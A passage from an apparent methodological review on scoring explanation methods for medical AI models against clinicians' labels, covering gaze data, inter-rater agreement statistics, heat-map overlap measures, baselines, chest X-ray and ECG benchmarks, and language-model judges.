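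Radiologists also look at places to rule out disease, so a long fixation doesn't always mark a sign of disease. Timing can help separate the two. In 200 REFLACX readings, radiologists were most likely to be looking inside the ellipse for a finding about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it, so an evaluator could give more weight to gaze from those moments. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026) uses REFLACX to build a separate gaze map for each finding. It cautions that comparing the map with the ellipses tests whether the map is in the right place, but not what the radiologist was thinking at each moment.

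Researchers also have to choose how to process the gaze recording. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) discards fixations shorter than 150 milliseconds as too brief for a person to process what they see. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) applies a threshold to turn gaze into a region, and acknowledges that the region may include areas the radiologist did not actively examine. The recorded gaze positions can also be wrong. On a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screen, the EGD-CXR tracker was off by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically, enough to miss a small nodule. REFLACX used a more precise tracker, but it needed recalibrating every 45 to 60 minutes, sometimes with more than five retries.

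Gaze is also not always faster for outlining. In *Gaze-Assisted Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), a stand-in for a radiologist outlined organs on CT scans with the help of software. Guiding the software by gaze took an average of 9.7 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for drawing a box.

Guidelines and published scores can supply labels without a clinician examining each patient. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, used SOFA, a score that grades organ failure, to decide which measurements in an intensive-care record were signs of severe illness. They checked whether attributions ranked those measurements highly. A rule like this labels the same data the same way every time, but it misses any relevant sign that the score leaves out. Yeo and colleagues call it a coarse proxy for clinical reasoning. Using guidelines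 to label regions of heart tracings (ECGs) has the same limitation, because the labels miss any relevant sign that the guidelines leave out.

A reference from the literature can also differ from a correct explanation in its level of detail. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of how eleven types of tumour look under the microscope. They drew on World Health Organization guidelines and published studies, and a pathologist removed vague or generic features. The descriptions are broad, so an explanation may be marked down for a specific detail that is correct. The descriptions also combine knowledge from many studies, so they may include features that are absent from the slides the model was given and that a correct explanation would not mention.

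### Labellers and disagreements

Labellers should be clinicians who make the diagnosis in practice, but not those whose reports supplied the model's training labels, because they may make the same errors as the model. One labeller is rarely enough. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single radiologist may bias their EGD-CXR dataset, because nobody can separate his personal habits from what radiologists generally consider relevant.

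Radiologists can read some images in common to measure their agreement and divide the rest to make the dataset larger, as in REFLACX. Its five chest radiologists first read the same 59 X-rays. They then met to discuss the five cases that had lowered their agreement most, simplified the list of findings and received written instructions. After reading another 50 X-rays in common, they each read about 500 separately.

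The discussion did not reliably improve agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) rose from 0.36 to 0.50. But it fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and from 0.77 to 0.47 for support devices such as tubes. The two rounds used different X-rays, so the discussion may not have caused these changes. An evaluator who revises the instructions should measure agreement again on new cases.

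When clinicians disagree, the evaluator can take a majority vote, average their labels, ask a senior colleague to decide, or have them discuss the case. Averaging preserves the most information. For example, a pixel that two of five radiologists outlined gets a value of 0.4. Discussion can correct oversights, but the most confident person may dominate it, and the agreed answer leaves no record of the disagreement. With any of these methods, it is best to keep every clinician's original labels. If the study needs a human benchmark, a separate group of clinicians must label the cases, as in Saporta and colleagues' work on chest X-rays.

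### Measuring agreement between clinicians

The percentage of cases on which two clinicians agree is misleading when a finding is rare. Suppose two radiologists each report a nodule on 5 of 100 X-rays, and only two of those X-rays are the same. They agree on 94 images, mostly because both saw nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each radiologist gave positive answers at the same rate but at random. In the example, p_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

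Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It uses the same formula, but p_o is the average share of rater pairs who agree on a case. To get p_e, the evaluator calculates the share of all answers in each category, squares these shares and adds them up.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator chooses how to weight each disagreement, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Alpha also works when each clinician has labelled only some of the cases.

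All of these statistics are unstable for rare findings. In the second round of REFLACX, kappa for an enlarged hilum (the area where vessels enter the lung) was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.36, which is compatible with anything from no agreement to considerable agreement.

Clinicians can also agree that a finding is present but disagree about where it is. For pleural abnormalities, kappa in the same round was 0.67, among the highest for any finding. But when two radiologists both reported one, their ellipses had an average IoU of only 0.27. For an enlarged heart, kappa was lower (0.55), but the IoU was 0.75, probably because the heart has a clear border. Anyone who scores heat maps needs to know how well clinicians agree on location, which kappa for the diagnosis does not measure.

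### How unreliable labels cap the score

If clinicians' labels contain a lot of noise, no attribution can match them closely. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not noise. For labels, one can estimate it from the correlation between clinicians who score the same features independently. The expected correlation between an attribution and the labels is then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{attribution}} \times R_{\text{labels}}}$$

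where r_true is the correlation without noise and each R is a reliability. Averaging the labels of several clinicians cancels some of the noise. If one clinician's reliability is R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k clinicians:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

With R₁ = 0.3, three clinicians reach 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 0.56 and ten reach 3 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81. The table shows the highest correlation to expect from an attribution with no noise of its own and a true correlation of 1.

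| Clinicians averaged | Reliability of the labels | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

With three such clinicians, the maximum expected correlation is 0.75 rather than 1, so an observed correlation of 0.60 corresponds to an estimated true correlation of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Reporting both figures is sensible because the corrected one depends on an estimate of reliability that may itself be poor.

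Attributions can be noisy too. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same patient can give different scores. If the reliability of these scores were 0.8, the cap with three clinicians would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. The evaluator can raise the cap by averaging several runs, which is much cheaper than recruiting more clinicians.

Both formulas assume that clinicians make their errors independently. If all of them overlook the same sign, averaging their labels increases reliability but does not correct the error. The formulas also apply only to correlations. Noisy outlines limit IoU too, but the square root does not give that limit.

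### Clear majorities with almost no agreement

Raters can show a clear overall preference even when agreement between them is low. Yeo and colleagues developed a method that groups the measurements behind a prediction into clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney function over certain hours. They compared it with Integrated Gradients, which scores each measurement separately. A language model turned each method's output into a short written explanation of a patient's risk of death. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two explanations for 50 intensive care stays, in random order, and could call a tie.

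| Question | Majority for the new method | Majority for Integrated Gradients | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Which reports its method's output more faithfully? | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The specialists answered the first two questions without knowing which method was which, and finalized their answers before seeing the output behind each explanation. The last question concerns only whether the text matches that output, so it does not test whether the method is faithful to the model.

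The majorities favour the new method on two of the questions, yet kappa is close to zero on the first and low on the other. Kappa measures whether raters make the same choice on the same cases, beyond what their overall preferences would produce. Suppose four raters each prefer method A in a random 70% of cases and method B in the rest. Two raters will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, which is the level expected by chance, so kappa is 0. But at least three of the four will prefer A in about 33 of 50 cases, and at least three will prefer B in about 4. The raters will split two to two in the rest. The actual result on clinical concepts is fairly close to this.

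Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to ties. On the faithfulness question, one specialist marked 45 comparisons as ties and another marked none. The paper also reports that on the clinical concepts question, when neither of two specialists marked a tie, they preferred the same method in 68% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because specialists who answered independently, but favored the new method as often as these did, would have matched in about 64% of those comparisons.

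The votes therefore support a claim about the method's explanations in general, but not about which explanation is better for a particular patient. Even the general preference may be due more to wording than to the choice of measurements. The new method named its concepts, using labels such as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury). When the researchers removed the names and descriptions and had a language model judge the explanations, it preferred the new method in 24 cases and Integrated Gradients in 23.

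### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of explanations for less than an hour with a specialist costs. In Yeo and colleagues' study, the model judge also preferred the new method overall on the first two questions, by 33 to 15 and 32 to 18. But on individual cases, it agreed with the specialists no more than chance would predict, with an average Cohen's kappa of −0.03 for concepts and −0.01 for usefulness. The specialists hardly agreed with each other on individual cases either, so this result doesn't prove that the model was a bad judge.

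Lazard and colleagues report much better results for a narrower job. Their explanations describe the tissue features that a classifier uses to recognise a type of tumour. The judge split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the reference description. It calculated the share of claims that were correct and the share of reference features that appeared in the explanation, then combined the two into an F1 score. A pathologist did the same for 47 explanations, and the two sets of F1 scores had a correlation of 0.87.

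The judge had an easier task than the specialists in the intensive-care study, because it only had to match one text to another after people had decided what was relevant. The 47 explanations also came from several methods, including one that scored barely better than randomly chosen concepts, and it is easier to tell very poor explanations from decent ones than to rank the decent ones. A judge that was consistently too generous could still produce a high correlation. Only one pathologist took part, so nobody knows whether two pathologists would have agreed more closely than the pathologist and the judge.

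The same language model, GPT-5.2, wrote and judged the explanations, so its judgements may be biased towards its own phrasing. Yeo and colleagues avoided this by using different models for the two jobs. Wording also affected the scores in Lazard and colleagues' study. When they rewrote and rejudged the explanation for lobular breast cancer 20 times from the same underlying concepts, F1 averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Judging a single version repeatedly gave a standard deviation of only 0.05, so most of the variation came from the rewriting. Evaluators should average scores over several versions of each explanation.

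A language model is therefore a reasonable assistant for comparing explanations with labels that clinicians have already written. Much less evidence supports letting it decide what is clinically relevant. Before relying on a model, an evaluator should have at least two clinicians judge the same sample independently, and check that the model agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other. If the clinicians disagree, the evaluator should clarify the question before looking for a better judge.

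## Scoring heat maps and signals against marked regions

Once clinicians have outlined the relevant regions, the evaluator has to score how well the attribution matches the outline. Every measure ignores some aspect of the match, which is how the heat map of the pleural effusion could count as a hit with an IoU of only 7.8%.

### The measures

Let G be the pixels inside the clinicians' outline and M the pixels of the heat map that lie above a threshold. In this notation, intersection over union is

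$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

Some studies instead report the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. For a single image, it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.40 corresponds to a Dice of 0.57. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing which measure each one uses.

The hit rate, from a test called the pointing game, is the percentage of maps whose hottest pixel lies inside the outline. It needs no threshold and is not very sensitive to a finding's exact borders, but it depends on a single pixel of each map.

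The share of relevance inside the region uses the whole map. If R_i is the attribution score of pixel i, with negative scores usually set to zero, the share is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}$$

Papers also call this coverage or relevance mass accuracy. A map can reach a perfect 1 by putting all its relevance in one corner of the outline, so the share doesn't show whether the map found the full extent of the disease. It also favours large regions, which catch more relevance by chance. The usual correction is

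$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - S_{\text{chance}}}{1 - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

where S_chance is the share that an attribution made without the model would put inside the region. For relevance spread evenly over the image, S_chance is the fraction of the image that the region occupies. A corrected share of 0 is chance level, 1 means that all the relevance is inside, and a negative value means that the map tends to avoid the region.

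In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) instead divide the share by the region's fraction of the image, which gives 1 for evenly spread relevance. The two corrections can rank maps differently. Suppose one map puts 40% of its relevance on a nodule that fills 5% of the image, and another puts 65% on an enlarged heart that fills 30%. Subtracting chance and rescaling so that the maximum is 1 gives 0.37 for the nodule and 0.50 for the heart. Dividing gives 8 for the nodule and 2.2 for the heart. Because of the heart's size, its score could not have exceeded 3.3. Division is therefore a poor choice for comparing findings of very different sizes.

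### Thresholds

Suppose a radiologist's outline contains 500 pixels, the thresholded heat map contains 1,500, and the two share 400. Together they cover 1,500 + 500 − 400 = 1,600 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 400 / 1,600 = 0.25. The map includes 400 of the 500 outlined pixels, so its recall is 0.80, but only 400 of its 1,500 pixels lie inside the outline, so its precision is 0.27.

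This map's IoU is only 0.25, even though it found most of the disease, because it is three times as large as the outline. Even if it had contained the whole outline, its IoU would have been only 500 / 1,500 = 0.33. A random map of 1,500 pixels would share about 75 pixels with the outline, for an IoU of about 75 / 1,925 = 0.04. Reporting precision and recall alongside IoU makes this kind of error visible.

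Now suppose the evaluator raises the threshold until 600 pixels remain, 350 of them inside the outline. The IoU rises to 350 / 750 = 0.47, although the attribution hasn't changed. An evaluator who tries many thresholds on the test images and reports the best score will therefore overstate the agreement.

One way to avoid this is Otsu's method, which uses only the heat map's values to pick the threshold that best separates high from low. Another is to find the threshold with the highest IoU on a separate set of images and keep it fixed. Saporta and colleagues tried both on their chest X-rays and found no significant difference in how the heat maps compared with radiologists. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a transformer that locates findings on chest X-rays, recommends the second approach for turning a map into a box.

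*CLARiTy* also recommends reporting results at several levels of strictness. Studies that use boxes often count a finding as located if the IoU exceeds some cut-off, and a method can look useful at one cut-off but not at another. At a cut-off of 0.5, the higher-resolution version of the transformer located 23.1% of nodules, while none of the methods it was compared with located more than 1.3%.

Evaluators can also avoid choosing a threshold by computing precision and recall at every threshold and measuring the area under the resulting curve. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) scores heat maps against outlines of collapsed lungs this way. The chance level for this area is the fraction of the image inside the outline, so it would be 0.05 in the example above. Readers used to the area under the ROC curve, where chance is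 0.5, can easily misjudge such a score.

### Baselines that ignore the model

A random heat map is a weak baseline because diseases do not appear in random places. An enlarged heart is near the middle of a chest X-ray, and fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lungs. A stronger baseline averages the outlines of a finding over a separate set of patients and uses the result as the heat map for every test patient. If an explanation method doesn't score higher than this map, its score may come entirely from the usual position of the disease.

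*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a model can score by choosing a finding's usual position. The researchers laid an 8-by-8 grid over chest X-rays, told AI models which finding was present, and asked for the square where it was most prominent. They scored these answers, which are not attributions, with a version of the hit rate. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 almost always chose a central square and was right 89.1% of the time. GPT-5 varied its answers more, as the real locations do, but was right only 72.0% of the time.

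Averaged over nine findings, GPT-5 picked the right square more often than GPT-4 (49.7% against 39.1%), because most findings vary more in position than an enlarged heart does. Picking a square at random would have been right 11.9% of the time. GPT-4's 89.1% for enlarged hearts is far above that, but it would not look like skill if compared with a baseline that always picks the middle.

For signals, the raw input is a useful baseline. The evaluator treats the height of the signal at each moment as if it were the attribution. An explanation method that scores no better than this baseline adds nothing to the signal the clinician can already see.

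### The chest X-ray benchmark

When Saporta and colleagues built their benchmark, published in 2022, they knew of no other public chest X-ray collection with expert outlines of many different findings. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to provide the human benchmark, and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers released outlines from the project as a dataset called CheXlocalize.

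"Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation" tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, generally did best, so the main comparison used this combination. Averaged over the ten findings, in relative terms, its mean IoU was 24.0% lower than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

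Results varied widely around the average, depending on the finding. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 76.2% below the human benchmark. It was significantly above the benchmark for atelectasis and consolidation, and more than twice as high for consolidation. Grad-CAM's hit rate, however, was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any finding, so the higher IoU doesn't mean that it was better than radiologists at finding consolidation. Consolidation often has no sharp border, so two careful radiologists can draw different outlines, and a broad heat map may overlap the reference better than either outline does.

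The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The classifier detected them very well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but the mean IoU was only 0.163 and the hit rate 0.355. The IoU is low partly because tubes are thin and the heat maps are coarse. Grad-CAM produced a 14-by-14 grid, which the researchers enlarged to fit images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide. If a tube is 20 pixels wide and runs straight through a row of cells, a map that marks exactly those cells has an IoU of about 0.14.

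Shape explains the low hit rate less easily. The classifier might have recognised devices from something nearby, or the Grad-CAM peak might have fallen just beside a thin tube. Across all findings, the heat maps matched the outlines better for large findings and worse for elongated or irregular ones.

To keep classification errors out of the comparison, Saporta and colleagues computed these scores only for X-rays on which the finding was present and was marked in both the reference and the map or benchmark. The benchmark radiologists knew which findings were present, whereas the classifier had to detect them, so a map could have scored badly because the classifier missed the disease. The main results therefore do not apply to false alarms.

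This design still can't show whether low overlap comes from a classifier that uses the wrong area, an explanation method that misrepresents a sound classifier, or both. Saporta and colleagues were most worried that a hospital would reject a sound classifier because of a bad heat map. They concluded that people should not rely on these maps to judge which part of an image a model uses.

### Later models on the same X-rays

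Heat maps from newer networks still locate findings less reliably than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on 520 findings from the benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Scores again depended heavily on the finding. In other test sets, the DenseNet's maps had a hit rate of 96.4% for enlarged hearts and 5.3% for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

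The transformer's low score may result from the use of Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method concentrated relevance on the chest. For the transformer, the images with the most concentrated relevance were broadly the same under LIME and SHAP, but Grad-CAM's results matched neither. The researchers therefore relied on LIME and SHAP for that model.

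*AtomEx* (2026) suggests that low overlap can have causes other than coarse maps. It explains a vision transformer with a scorecard of whole-number points. The scorecard reproduced the transformer's answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.94, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative answers. But the scorecard's regions had an IoU of only about 0.24 with radiologists' outlines of effusions and 0.27 with their outlines of oedema (fluid in the lungs). Doubling the grid's resolution in each direction barely changed either figure. The transformer may use only part of each finding, or areas outside it, although a scorecard can match a model's answers while using different parts of the image.

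### Heart tracings and guideline regions

An ECG shows the heart's electrical activity as a line. Each heartbeat appears as a small bump (the P wave), a tall spike (the QRS complex, whose highest point is usually the R peak), and a broader bump (the T wave). The nearly flat stretch between the spike and the T wave is the ST segment. For many conditions, medical guidelines specify which part to inspect, and evaluators can use that part as the relevance label.

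Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, used this to test 13 explanation methods, all of which use gradients or pass relevance back through the network. They trained four convolutional networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. Each network detected one condition, and two cardiologists helped turn the guidelines into a time window for each:

- Atrioventricular block, in which signals from the upper to the lower chambers are slow or fail to arrive: the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex.
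- Myocardial ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle: the ST segment.
- Right and left bundle branch block, in which the signal spreads late through one side of the heart: the QRS complex.

The first two windows contain mostly low voltages and the QRS complex contains the highest, so a method that simply scores high voltages as important should do well on the bundle branch blocks and badly on the other conditions.

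The researchers used only recordings that the network had correctly classified as positive. They took two heartbeats from each, stretched or compressed them to 500 time steps, and kept only positive relevance values of at least 5% of the maximum. They added up the relevance inside the window over all heartbeats and all 12 leads (the separate traces of an ECG) and divided by the total relevance. With random noise, between 31.9% and 38.1% of the relevance fell inside the windows, depending on the condition, and they used these figures to correct for chance.

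The table gives the corrected shares, in per cent, for five of the methods and for the raw signal. SIGN is a modification that Gumpfer and colleagues proposed in earlier work, and LRP-ε is one of the LRP rules.

| Attribution | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient × input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
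| Gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Raw signal | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

For ischaemia, LRP-ε put only 4.6% of its relevance on the ST segment, while its SIGN variant put 63.8% there. Chance was 38.1%, so the shares corrected for chance are −54.0% and 41.5%. A method that put no relevance there would have scored about −62%.

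Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition, although four of them fell below by less than nine percentage points. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst condition, because a hospital would probably choose one method and apply it to every patient. This changes the order considerably. DeepSHAP, for example, came sixth on average but second to last on its worst condition.

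The raw signal scored well above chance on both bundle branch blocks, even though it contains no information about the networks. High scores on those conditions are therefore weak evidence for the many methods that follow voltage. Gumpfer and colleagues computed the rank correlation between relevance and voltage, which is 1 if both put the moments in the same order. Averaged over the four conditions, it was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.67 for LRP-ε, but 0.16 for LRP-ε with SIGN.

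The formulas partly explain this. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient at each moment by the voltage, so a nearly flat ST segment gets little relevance even if the network is very sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from a baseline, which equals the voltage if the baseline is a flat line at zero. The SIGN variants use the sign of the voltage and ignore its size.

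Gumpfer and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on the edges of the windows. Moving each edge by up to 10 time steps left the ranking broadly the same. When they widened the windows by 20 steps, several methods that follow voltage rose above chance on every condition, because the windows for the flat segments now included part of the QRS complex. A small labelling error can therefore affect the results greatly when the relevant region lies next to a prominent one.

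The windows apply to all 12 leads, even though guidelines name particular leads for some conditions, so a method gets credit for assigning relevance at the right moment in the wrong lead. Gumpfer and colleagues also have a stake in the result because they developed SIGN. They disclose this, and they released their code and tested every method in the same way.

### Could low coverage be true of the model?

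Each comparison in the ECG study uses one network and one set of recordings, so the difference between 4.6% and 63.8% must come from the explanation methods, as Gumpfer and colleagues say. They add that methods which disagree this much cannot all represent the network equally well. That is less certain, because the methods may measure different things.

In an invented example, a model adds 2 times the voltage of the ST segment to 0.5 times the voltage of the R peak. For a patient with an ST voltage of 0.1 millivolts and an R peak of 1 millivolt, the output is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Gradient × input attributes 0.2 of this, or 29%, to the ST segment and 0.5 to the R peak, which together equal the exact difference between this output and the output for a flat line. The SIGN variant does not use the size of the voltages, and attributes 2 out of 2.5, or 80%, to the ST segment.

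Suppose a healthy person also has an R peak of 1 millivolt but an ST voltage of 0. The model's output is 0.2 higher for the patient than for the healthy person, and the ST segment accounts for all of the difference. A doctor who asks why the model's output suggests ischaemia probably wants this comparison. The 29% is correct, but it comes from comparing the patient with a flat line.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of baseline matters by applying Integrated Gradients to the same classifiers with different baselines. One dataset contained pressure recordings from the oesophagus, in which disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure. With a baseline of zero, a diseased area with almost no pressure gets almost no relevance, just as dark pixels do with a black baseline. The researchers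 therefore used AI to generate a healthy version of each patient's recording to use as the baseline.

This change alone raised the share of relevance inside the marked region from 15% to 28%. The best healthy baselines also raised it from 8% to 15% on chest X-rays and from 35% to 40% on brain MRIs. A low share can therefore be largely due to the baseline, although most of the relevance still lay outside the region in all three datasets.

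The other possibility is that the ischaemia network actually relies on the tall parts of the heartbeat, perhaps the height of the R peak or the shape of the T wave. Changes in the T wave can be a sign of ischaemia, but the window for ischaemia ends where the T wave begins. If the network used the T wave, a faithful attribution would get a low score even though relying on the T wave is medically sound.

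Gumpfer and colleagues give three reasons to think that their networks use the guideline regions. The networks were accurate (AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99), the study included only correct positive predictions, and an earlier study of the same type of network found that relevance was broadly concentrated on the leads that guidelines recommend. These reasons are not conclusive, because a network can reach the right answer from another part of the heartbeat, and the earlier study also relied on attributions. The researchers accept this and say that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

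There is better evidence that the methods are biased towards high voltage. Methods that multiply by the input produced similar patterns for all four networks, although the conditions have different signs. These patterns could be accurate only if all four networks relied on high voltages in much the same way. That is possible because they share a design, but multiplying by voltage would tend to produce such patterns whatever the networks relied on.

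The plain gradient's result is harder to explain because the method doesn't multiply by voltage. It also scored slightly below chance on ischaemia and scattered its relevance along the heartbeat. This might just be noise, which is common in gradients, but the network might also use more of the heartbeat than the ST segment.

The study therefore gives good reason to distrust several popular methods on low-voltage parts of an ECG, but it doesn't show that the SIGN variants are more faithful to the networks. A direct test would replace the ST segment with one from a healthy person and check whether the predicted probability of ischaemia falls. Gumpfer and colleagues avoided such tests because an altered heartbeat may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

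### Two smaller studies

The two large studies each had either labels for hundreds of cases or a rule that covered every case. Agreement scores are much harder to interpret when only a few cases are labelled.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues trained a network to recognise a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI. They had 1,371 images, but a senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on only five. On average, 30% of the relevance in the network's heat maps fell inside these outlines. The five shares were 14%, 16%, 33%, 6% and 80%, so the average drops to 17% without the last image.

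Seven other radiologists then outlined the same five images. The last heat map had 80% of its relevance inside the senior radiologist's outline, 84% inside one colleague's, 2% inside another's and none inside a third's. If only one radiologist had outlined the image, the map could have scored very high or zero, depending on who drew the outline.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also used relevance rank accuracy. If the reference outline contains K pixels, this is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the outline. The heat maps averaged 0.39, higher than five of the seven radiologists. The researchers took this as a sign that the network picks out the most important spot better than most individual radiologists.

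A radiologist's outline doesn't rank the pixels inside it, so that conclusion doesn't follow. An outline that is accurate but much smaller than the reference can't supply K correct pixels. One radiologist had 97% of the marked area inside the reference but a rank accuracy of only 0.25, as expected from a small, careful outline. The radiologists were unimpressed by the heat maps. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

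The second study concerns CineECG, a technique that converts an ECG into a 3D path showing how electrical activity moves through the heart. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell normal from abnormal ECGs. They computed its attributions on the ordinary 12-lead signal and transferred them to the 3D path. Two experts marked the important time segments in 20 recordings. The transferred attributions reached a Dice score of 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the original attributions, and the researchers concluded that the transfer improves the match with clinicians.

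However, the two scores use different labels because the experts marked the ordinary ECG and the three-dimensional path separately. The researchers also chose the threshold, the explanation method and the way of processing its scores that gave the highest Dice on the same 20 cases. Their confidence intervals do not account for this choice.

Tuning for Dice can also reward a map for marking almost everything. If experts mark a fraction f of a signal, an attribution that marks all of it has a Dice score of 2f / (1 + f), which is 0.56 when f is 0.39. Dobiczek and colleagues acknowledge that a best threshold near zero would be a warning sign, but they compare their scores with those of other attributions, not with this baseline.

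The paper's results suggest that the baseline would be high, and that even an uninformative attribution may get a Dice score close to 0.5 on these recordings. A second network, trained directly on the three-dimensional path, produced attributions with a Dice score of 0.49, but their rank correlation with the experts' labels was only 0.03.

The study by Dobiczek and colleagues supports one finding from the larger ECG study. In a recording they examined closely, relevance collapsed wherever the signal crossed zero and was mostly low along the T wave. They used Integrated Gradients on a different network, which makes it more likely that the explanation method causes this pattern.

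### Reading a low score and a high one

Before deciding what caused a low score, an evaluator should find out what score was achievable. If a second group of clinicians also matches the reference poorly, the finding may have no clear border, and hit rate will be more informative than IoU. If the map's grid is coarser than the finding, a high IoU is not possible, but precision and recall will show whether the map is merely too large.

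The next step is to explain the same predictions with another type of method or a different baseline. A large jump in the score, like the one from 4.6% to 63.8%, shows that the low figure depended on the method. If several unrelated methods all highlight the same place outside the region, the model becomes the most likely cause of the mismatch. But Gumpfer and colleagues point out that agreement scores still can't distinguish a shortcut in the model from a bias that all the methods share.

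A high score should exceed the score obtained by using the finding's average location or the raw signal as the explanation, for each finding separately. An average over ten findings can hide complete failure on small nodules. A high score that meets this test is good evidence that the maps usually mark the right anatomy.

Agreement with experts' markings is a poor reason to trust a particular prediction. In the CineECG study, the transferred attributions matched the experts' markings slightly better when the network's diagnosis was wrong (a Dice score of 0.57) than when it was right (0.50). With only 20 cases, this difference could be chance. Chapagai and colleagues looked for the same problem in 303,768 decisions per model, using X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. A false alarm has no marked region to compare against, so they measured how concentrated the relevance was on the chest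 as a whole.

The DenseNet's heat maps were about equally concentrated for correct and false alarms at the hospital that supplied the training data. In Vietnam, concentration predicted correctness to some extent, but adding it to an error detector based on the model's confidence made the detector worse. The researchers had fitted the detector at the original hospital, where more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, whereas in Vietnam they were more often right.

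Confidence alone was better than heat map concentration at filtering out false alarms. In the Vietnamese data, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%.

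## Scoring feature rankings against clinicians' rankings

Many clinical models use a table of laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses instead of an image. Evaluators can rank the features (the table's columns) for one patient by the size of their attribution scores. To rank features for the model as a whole, they usually average the absolute scores over many patients. Clinicians can rank the same features or rate each one from 1 to 5. But the lists are short and the features overlap in what they measure, so two rankings can agree or disagree for reasons that have little to do with the explanation's quality.

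### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, and clinicians and the model's attributions rank its six features like this:

| Feature | Clinicians' rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Age | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Temperature | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Sodium | 6 | 5 | 1 |

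Spearman's rho uses the difference d between the two ranks of each feature:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

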